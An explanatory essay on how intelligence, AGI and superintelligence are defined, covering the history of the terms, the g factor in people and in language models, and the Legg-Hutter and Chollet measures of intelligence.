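# Kinds of intelligence and the definitions of AGI and superintelligence

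## Why the words "intelligence", "AGI" and "ASI" need defining

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Neither term has an agreed definition, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against a well-educated adult and counts only a score of 100 per cent as AGI. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser (2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*) that AGI arrived when machines mastered language. By that criterion, GPT-5 is AGI, and so are models several years older.

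The two sides need not disagree about a single test result. They disagree about when to apply a word.

Some definitions in this field sort intelligence into kinds, and others set a threshold that a system must meet. Hendrycks and colleagues sort it into ten broad abilities, among them working memory, visual processing and mathematics. They base these on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test scores. The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom instead describes three nested levels in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023). "Immediate" intelligence is rational choice in the here and now, "cumulative" intelligence adds lifelong learning, and "full-spectrum" intelligence adds language, self-awareness, feelings, collaboration and much else that people have. Such schemes can be criticized as clumsy or incomplete, but they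 don't set a standard that a system can pass or fail.

A threshold definition sets the point at which a system counts as AGI or superintelligence. It needs someone to compare the system with, a range of tasks and a standard of success. Hendrycks and colleagues base theirs on their typology: each of the ten abilities is worth up to ten points, and AGI requires all hundred. GPT-5 scored ten for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, and further improvement in mathematics could not make up the missing points. What a threshold measures matters more than how high it is set, because one based on level of performance alone would include a pocket calculator. Musser observes that breadth and level are separate dimensions: a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

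### Four sorts of definition

A definition can be wrong in different ways, depending on its purpose. Some definitions report how people use a word. The *American Heritage Dictionary* of 2000 defined "intelligence" as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", which would be wrong if English speakers didn't use the word that way. An accurate report of how people use "AGI" would now have to list many meanings. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who use the term mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

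Someone who stipulates a definition says how they will use a word, without claiming that others use it that way. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing about a model from the AI company Anthropic, uses AGI to mean a system that equals the majority of human experts at most of the mental work that can be done on a computer. The author warns that this leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. Contracts can also stipulate meanings. Microsoft's 2019 agreement with OpenAI covered the models that OpenAI developed up to, but not including, AGI, so the partners needed to know where AGI began. Their 2023 contract put the line at technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to reporting by The Information recounted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026). A stipulation can't be false, but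 this one is misleading because profits depend on more than a system's abilities. A brilliant system that its maker gave away would not qualify, while a much less capable one might if its maker had a monopoly.

The profit clause is also an operational definition, meaning that it defines a term by the test or measurement used to apply it. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a blunt example in 1923: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests." People with rival theories can run the same test and get the same answer, but something may pass without the abilities the test was meant to detect. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge, reading a typed conversation, cannot reliably tell it from a person. Kahn recalls that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed a live contest of this kind in 2014 while lacking most human cognitive skills. Anyone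 who concludes that the contest was a poor test, rather than that Goostman was intelligent, is already relying on another idea of intelligence.

One way to define intelligence is to give a theory of what it is. The best-known theory in AI comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) explains that learning and understanding need no separate mention, because an agent that lacked them would not succeed in many environments. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they gave the idea a mathematical form and conceded that some researchers would disagree with it. A theory can be wrong about what it describes. It can also be a reason to reject both the ordinary use of a word and the result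 of a test. For example, physiologists hold that a fever is a rise in the temperature that the brain works to maintain, so they don't count a runner who has merely overheated as having one, however high the thermometer reads.

### Legg and Hutter's collection

Legg and Hutter based their definition on a survey of more than seventy informal definitions of intelligence: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and group statements, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. They think these definitions disagree less than they seem to, and that many make the same point in different words. On their reading, three features recur: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. The definition above combines these features.

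Part of the list supports them, especially the definitions from AI. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote of "the ability to achieve goals in the world", and several of his colleagues wrote something similar. The psychologists' definitions differ more. Anne Anastasi denied that intelligence is a single ability and called it a composite of several functions that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. Arthur Jensen called it a general factor that runs through all types of performance. These two definitions differ in more than wording. Cyril Burt excluded everything emotional or moral from the concept, whereas George Stoddard's definition included social value and resistance to emotional forces.

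Some of the differences affect how we judge machines. The AI researcher Roger Schank held that "intelligence means getting better over time", which makes GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories close to disqualifying. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet and use vast computing power on simple queries. Such inefficiency counts heavily against a system under Kurzweil's definition but is irrelevant under Legg and Hutter's, which leaves out the resources used to achieve goals.

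Legg and Hutter admit that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, and they recommend theirs as concise, precise and general. Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen thinks it may be unrealistic to expect more effort and synthesis to produce a universal definition, and instead offers a list of features, each a matter of degree.

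### Vagueness, ambiguity and equivocation

A word is vague when its meaning has no sharp boundary, as with "tall" or "bald". An early book on AGI required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and an ability to solve "a variety of complex problems", and Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used the same adjective in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that general intelligence in machines already exists "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Vagueness does little harm in clear cases, since nobody has to define "reasonable" to know that a calculator is not AGI. In borderline cases, the remedy is to draw a line and accept that it is somewhat arbitrary, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they don't count a system that scores 99 as AGI.

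A word can also be ambiguous, with two or more separate meanings, like "bank". Drawing a line does not fix this. Nguyen compares four well-known verdicts on AI. Microsoft researchers saw the language model GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, believes that such models understand language as people do. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, ranks current systems below a household cat. A critic sees little reason to expect intelligence from models with so many more parameters than they should need. Nguyen argues that the four are judging performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency, and that the debate would be clearer if each had its own word.

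That is right, but it probably understates the disagreement. Hinton thinks the models understand, and LeCun thinks they do not understand the world. Separate words would help them state their disagreement but would not resolve all of it.

Equivocation occurs when an ambiguous word changes its meaning in the middle of an argument. For example, someone might argue that Sam is a poor pianist, that poor people qualify for reduced rent, and that Sam therefore qualifies for reduced rent. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow, because "poor" means unskilled in the first and short of money in the second.

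Arguments about AGI go wrong when people use the term in different senses without noticing. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about AGI in an unusual sense, that of an AI able to start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. The remark made headlines, and readers would have misunderstood it if they took AGI in the usual sense and concluded that machines now match people across the range of mental tasks. In the same conversation, Kahn reports, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points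 out that he gave no definition or test, so each listener could supply their own.

AGI is easily confused with superintelligence. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, introduces "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as a single thing that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. When the terms are used this way, readers can mistake evidence that a system is broadly competent for evidence that it far surpasses humans.

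### Where the terms came from

A term for machines far above human level came before one for machines at human level. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. AI researchers of that period assumed that the aim was to build machines with a broad range of abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight."

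Over the following decades, the field produced mostly narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, often better than any person, and nothing else. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That same year, Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons and arms races. It is the earliest reported use of the phrase, and few people noticed it.

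The term came into circulation through a book on broadly capable AI that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. They wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI", and Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the editors decided against "strong AI", the phrase Kurzweil used, because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd description of Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel liked that "general" echoed the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. He also conceded that no real system is ever totally general.

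Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described the new name, "AGI", to Scientific American as an attempt to recover the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that made everyone else's research sound frivolous, although some of that narrow research, such as work on games, later helped the whole field. "Narrow" has since also become ambiguous. Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next word of a text, but people use it for an open-ended range of others. Whether it counts as narrow or general therefore depends on whether one considers its training or its use. This helps explain why *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) classifies generative AI as narrow AI, while Agüera y Arcas calls the same technology AGI.

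The meaning of "AGI" narrowed as the term spread. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how this happened. The term first covered any task a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged, it came to cover tasks a person can do at a computer. More recently, some people have narrowed it further to most of the economically valuable tasks among those. OpenAI's 2018 charter contributed to this economic definition by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

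"Superintelligence" became the usual replacement for Good's phrase after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book under that title in 2014. The people who had promoted "AGI" saw the two terms as stages in the same progression. They expected machines to pass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point", and keep improving. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane complain that writers now use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

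### Three questions that turn on the definitions

Someone deciding whether to buy a piece of software can judge it on quality and price. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he does not think it matters whether language models are generally intelligent, and for that buyer he is right. But OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to the term "AGI", and governments have begun to put it into policy. Pei Wang of Temple University thinks it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Three larger questions also depend on which definition is used.

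How we describe the differences between AI and human minds depends on how we define intelligence. If we measure it with a set of human mental tests, any difference from the human pattern appears as a deficit or a surplus. Under a definition based on success at goals in many environments, a machine could be highly intelligent and have almost nothing in common with a person.

When AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. Musser notes that AGI came years ago by some older definitions, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. Two forecasters who give dates twenty years apart may hold the same view of the technology but define AGI differently.

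The risks also depend on which definition is meant. In 1997, Gubrud worried that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, since each side would feel pressed to build up its forces first. That danger requires machines that can run factories without people, but not a machine cleverer than everyone alive. An argument that humanity could lose control to such a machine needs separate evidence that one is possible.

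## General intelligence in people and in machines

Psychologists and AI researchers usually mean different things by "general intelligence". Psychologists use it in the common-factor sense, for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. Most AI researchers use it for breadth, meaning competence across a wide range of tasks. Rosenbloom, for example, calls an agent general if it can work appropriately on a broad range of goals, and notes that people usually have in mind the range a human can handle. A single machine can have this breadth, but a correlation between test scores can only be found by testing many individuals.

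### How to extract the g factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that it arises because one quantity, which he labelled g, contributes to every test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests in people at 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means that one set of scores doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly.

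The table below gives invented but realistic correlations among four tests taken by a large group of people. In the digit-span test, people repeat a string of digits from memory.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

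Spearman's model treats each test score as the person's g multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus whatever affects that test alone, such as a knack for repeating digits. If the test-specific parts are uncorrelated, two tests can correlate only because both depend on g. With all scores on a common scale, the correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings.

The last step is to find four loadings whose products match the table. We can find vocabulary's loading by multiplying its correlation with arithmetic by its correlation with puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, leaving the square of vocabulary's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.8. Its correlation with arithmetic is 0.56, so arithmetic has a loading of 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7.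 The same division gives 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit span.

These steps used four of the six correlations, so the other two can check the result. Arithmetic and digit span should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and puzzles and digit span at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and they do. Real tables don't fit this neatly, so statisticians use software to find the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations together.

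The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, for an average of 43.5. In real samples of people, g accounts for 40 to 50 per cent, according to Ilić and Gignac. A person's g score is a weighted sum of their test scores, in which vocabulary counts most because it has the highest loading.

Many studies of AI use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most total variation, including variation specific to single tests, without assuming Spearman's model. This gives higher figures. For the data in the table above, the first component captures 57 per cent of the variation, compared with 43.5 per cent for the factor.

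The general factor, g, is robust in people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that separately constructed sets of tests yield g factors that correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Researchers have also reported a general factor in dogs, orangutans and deer.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

A single factor rarely accounts for all the correlations in a large table. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, tend to correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g would predict. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which Hendrycks and colleagues built their AGI score, handles this by arranging abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as knowledge of mathematics or of law. The middle layer groups narrow abilities that correlate strongly into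 about sixteen broad ones, including short-term memory, visual processing, processing speed, and reading and writing. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, and the top layer is g, which summarises them.

The best-known broad abilities are fluid and crystallised intelligence, which the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished in the 1940s. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes fluid intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge, and crystallised intelligence as the knowledge and skills gained through learning and experience. The standard test of fluid intelligence is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. Vocabulary tests measure crystallised intelligence. The two abilities correlate among people of the same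 age, but fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary can keep growing for decades.

Whether a problem is novel depends on who is solving it. A grandmaster who recognises a chess position can answer from memory, while a beginner has to reason it out, so the same position tests crystallised intelligence in the grandmaster and fluid intelligence in the beginner. It is especially hard to tell which kind a problem tests in a language model, because a puzzle new to almost every person may resemble thousands of examples in the model's training data.

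### What produces the correlations

Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Most of the debate is about the cause. Hardly anyone disputes the regularity, although some psychologists, including Howard Gardner, think it hides abilities worth distinguishing.

Spearman thought g had a single cause, which he called mental energy. Arthur Jensen later proposed that g came from the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and other researchers have pointed to a network that links the parietal and frontal regions of the brain. On any of these views, g is something a person has more or less of.

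In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests can correlate without a single general ability behind them. Suppose the mind consists of a hundred small, unrelated processes, and the roll of a die represents how well each one works. Each test draws on fifty of them at random, and a person's score is the total of those fifty dice. Any two tests will share about twenty-five dice, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, close to the average in real data, even though no process is used in every test. Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, is a more psychological version of this idea. In this theory, many tests draw on the same few processes for controlling attention, and a weakness in those processes limits performance on all of those tests.

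Mutual reinforcement could also explain why abilities correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities begin more or less independent and help one another grow. A large vocabulary makes it easier for a child to follow an explanation of fractions, and understanding fractions helps her make sense of more of what she reads. In this account, abilities correlate by adulthood without having had a common cause at the start.

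All these accounts predict that adults' scores on different tests will correlate positively, so factor analysis of those scores cannot decide between them. Following children over several years is more informative, because if abilities reinforce each other, gains in one should precede gains in another. The accounts also differ on what to expect from training. If the correlations have a single cause, strengthening it would improve performance on every task, but if they come from overlapping processes, improving one process would help only with the tasks that use it.

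### Why g says nothing directly about a single machine

The g factor summarises differences between individuals. If a thousand people had exactly the same abilities, their true scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations between tests and no g, however well each person could reason. Researchers also cannot calculate g for a single machine, because a correlation between tests requires scores from more than one test-taker.

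Factor loadings from human data don't help measure general intelligence in machines, because they describe how abilities go together in people, who have similar brains and upbringings. For example, a person who can repeat twelve digits probably has an above-average vocabulary, but a tape recorder can repeat a thousand digits and understands no words. Applying the human loadings to a machine's test results would produce a g score, but the evidence that such scores predict success at work comes from people.

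Researchers can instead look for a factor across many machines. Krakauer points out that this population differs from a sample of people. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as their competitors, and tune it for well-known tests. These practices can produce correlations without any common mechanism inside the models.

A general factor also does not measure how capable anything is. Ilić and Gignac recount a proposal that AGI should mean the positive manifold instead of human-level ability, because general intelligence in people exists at every level of ability. By that definition, a group of weak language models has AGI if their scores on different tests correlate, but a group of perfect models does not, because they would all get full marks and there would be no variation to analyse. This use of the term is consistent, but readers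 could easily mistake it for a claim about breadth.

### Common factors across AI models

To apply the analysis to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, examined models from around the time of GPT-3 and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). Ilić and Gignac studied many more models and found one strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one, as did Krakauer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise found that a single dimension dominates the scores in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

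| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33, 31 and 17% for three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for a general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% for a general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for the first component |
| Epoch AI | not stated | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about half for the first component |

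The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors mainly to changes in the population of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their three-factor solution fit the data poorly, and their factors correlated with one another. But they also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain if both depend on a single ability.

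Human categories of ability do not transfer neatly to machines. Ilić and Gignac expected four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to appear beneath the general factor, but that statistical model gave impossible results, so they settled on a single additional factor for knowledge and reading. It is also unclear which ability a benchmark measures. They counted HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a short scene, as a test of fluid reasoning, whereas Burnell and colleagues had labelled it domain knowledge.

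The general factor looks stronger in models than in people, partly for mundane reasons. Ilić and Gignac note that their tests often had hundreds of questions, that models don't get tired, and that none of the tests covered spatial ability. More importantly, the models in these studies differ enormously in size and age, which raises the correlations between tests. Similarly, shoe size will correlate with vocabulary in a group that includes both four-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, but cautions that models released far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

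Two studies tried to remove the effects of model size or release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared 4,395 models on 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. He suspects that the general factors in earlier studies partly reflected model size. Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, which reduced the first component's share of variance from 90 to 77 per cent. Size and date therefore explain some of the pattern, but it persisted in both studies.

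Krakauer believes that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later figure comes from only four models, which he concedes is too few to establish a trend. He also reports that after he subtracted the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between them turned negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this follows from arithmetic, because the component weighted the benchmarks almost equally. What remained of each model's scores therefore had to add up to nearly zero, and five such remainders of similar size will correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like. It is more informative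 that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, reports that test scores are also less closely correlated among the best models. Wang measured how many independent dimensions a set of scores contains, which is 1 if a single factor explains everything and 6 if six tests are unrelated. The result was 1.88 across 458 models on six benchmarks, and 2.86 in the top half. Some increase was inevitable, because selecting models by their average score removes much of the variation in overall ability. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but is a poor guide to who is best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

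The choice of tests may matter more than the choice of models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a small group of recent models an image version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of fluid intelligence in people. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. This figure is very uncertain with so few models, but it suggests that a general factor derived from text-heavy benchmarks may not extend to abilities that people would consider central to intelligence.

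Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A second, much weaker dimension is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. In a contingent world, a high general score would be weak evidence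 about any ability that developers had not worked on.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, concerns breadth, so it can apply to one machine without a population to compare it with. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
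- μ is an environment, a program that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated economy.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
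- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that these weighted rewards are to be added up over all environments, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total: the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy version with three environments shows how this rewards breadth while giving the simplest environments the most weight. If their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores 0.525, slightly more than the specialist. If the generalist earned only 0.5 in each, it would score about 0.44, less than the specialist.

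Nobody can calculate the real total, because there are infinitely many environments and K is uncomputable. To see why K is uncomputable, suppose a program could work out the complexity of anything. A programmer could use it to write a short program that searches for the first string of symbols with a complexity of more than a million bits and prints it. But that short program would produce the string, so the string's complexity would be far less than a million bits, a contradiction. In practice, even after finding a shorter program for something, one can't in general prove that it is the shortest.

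A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language in which it is written (technically, the reference machine). If the two program lengths in the toy example were swapped, so that the one-bit program needed three bits and the three-bit program needed one, the specialist's score would drop from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay the same. Such differences can be decisive here, even though mathematicians often dismiss them because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. An extra hundred bits would divide an environment's weight by 2 to the power 100.

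Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how heavily the score can depend on the choice of language. They constructed languages in which a very short program describes an environment that rewards an agent only until it first departs from a particular pattern of behaviour. Because the program is so short, that environment dominates the sum. With a suitable language, any computable agent, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an optimally intelligent agent, can score close to zero when the language used for the measurement differs from the one built into it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

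Requiring a natural programming language, without instructions contrived to favour an agent, would rule out the worst cases, but the formula does not specify which languages are natural. Someone must decide how much each environment matters before the formula can give "a wide range of environments" an exact meaning.

### Chollet's measure

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that measures of this kind confuse intelligence with skill. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weights, his measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks of the following ratio:

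$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, and experience is what it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it learned in. If two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, one after a thousand practice games and the other after a hundred million, the program that needed fewer games is more intelligent. A third program that plays just as well because its maker stored a large library of positions in it gets little credit, since its priors are so large.

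Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, gives full credit for built-in knowledge. It favours fast learners to some extent, because an agent loses reward while it is still learning, but an agent that starts with the right knowledge loses nothing. A language model trained on a large part of the internet may succeed in a great many environments and yet have learned very inefficiently, so it could score high on this formula and low on a measure of learning efficiency. Ilić and Gignac make a similar distinction when they leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement.

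The full version of Chollet's measure also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and it is hard to say how much a model trained on trillions of words already knows about a given task. He therefore devised a test, ARC, in which a solver sees a few examples of a change to a grid of coloured squares and must apply the same change to a new grid. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with their scores on ARC's successor, ARC-AGI-2. Only six models had both scores, but the result fits the idea that the two tests measure a common ability that standard benchmarks miss.

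Chollet limited his range of tasks to those people can do, and wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Some of his critics think the limits he accepts are too great for the word "general" to be worth keeping.

### The argument that nothing is general

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that no intelligence is truly general, including human intelligence. They say people seem general only because we judge generality by the tasks we happen to be good at. Evolution equipped us to move around, see and plan, but not to navigate by echo as bats do. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom ordinary computers easily beat at chess even though he is widely considered the best player in history. They infer that he is good at chess for a human, but that humans as a species are bad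 at it.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis claims that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They reply that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true. For example, a person with unlimited paper could carry out every step of a chess program by hand, but finishing a game would take too long.

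They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to this theorem, any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose someone sees the first two symbols in a row of three zeros and ones and has to guess the third. One strategy is to repeat the second symbol, and another is to switch to the other symbol. Each possible opening pair is followed by a zero in one row and a one in another, so every strategy is right in exactly four of the eight possible rows.

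Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition covering everything computable sets an impossible goal. They also argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. For both reasons, they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They reject definitions limited to human tasks, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, as inconsistent, because these definitions are supposed to be general but cover only a subset of tasks.

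The usual reply is that the theorem weights all possible tasks equally, while the real world is structured. If the three symbols record whether it rained on successive days, repeating the last one is the better strategy, since weather tends to persist. Most of the tasks in the theorem's average have no such regularity. There are 1,024 rows of ten zeros and ones, and 2 to the power 1,024 ways of sorting them into two groups. Almost all of these follow no rule shorter than a complete list. Failing to learn them does no harm, and a method that did badly on all of them could still be excellent at physics, law and cooking.

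This reply successfully rebuts the argument from the theorem. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight, so some agents do better than others. It also measures intelligence by degree, so it does not require strong performance in every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problems, and accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

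Their argument about resources is stronger. Even in a structured world, tasks can compete for a model's capacity, and training on one can make it worse at another. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what focusing on one problem can achieve. How often such trade-offs occur is an empirical question. The positive correlations among language models suggest that they have not been severe on common benchmarks. But those studies compare models of very different sizes, and a large general model could beat a small specialist even at the specialist's own task while still doing worse than a specialist of its own size.

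The remaining disagreement is partly about what "general" means. If it means able to do any computable task, no person or machine qualifies. But the word can also mean broad, as in a general store, which doesn't sell everything. People are generally intelligent in this sense because they are competent across a broad range of the tasks the world presents, and a machine might be too.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

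Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills. They don't expect one model to do everything, and prefer a range of specialists, with one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry.

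Their definition resembles Chollet's in emphasizing learning over existing skill, but it does not use comparison with humans as the benchmark for progress. It departs from generality less than they suggest. A system that could learn to do every human task better than humans would be general in the sense of breadth, and more capable than many definitions of AGI require. They avoid the charge of infeasibility by considering only useful tasks, but defenders of AGI can do the same.

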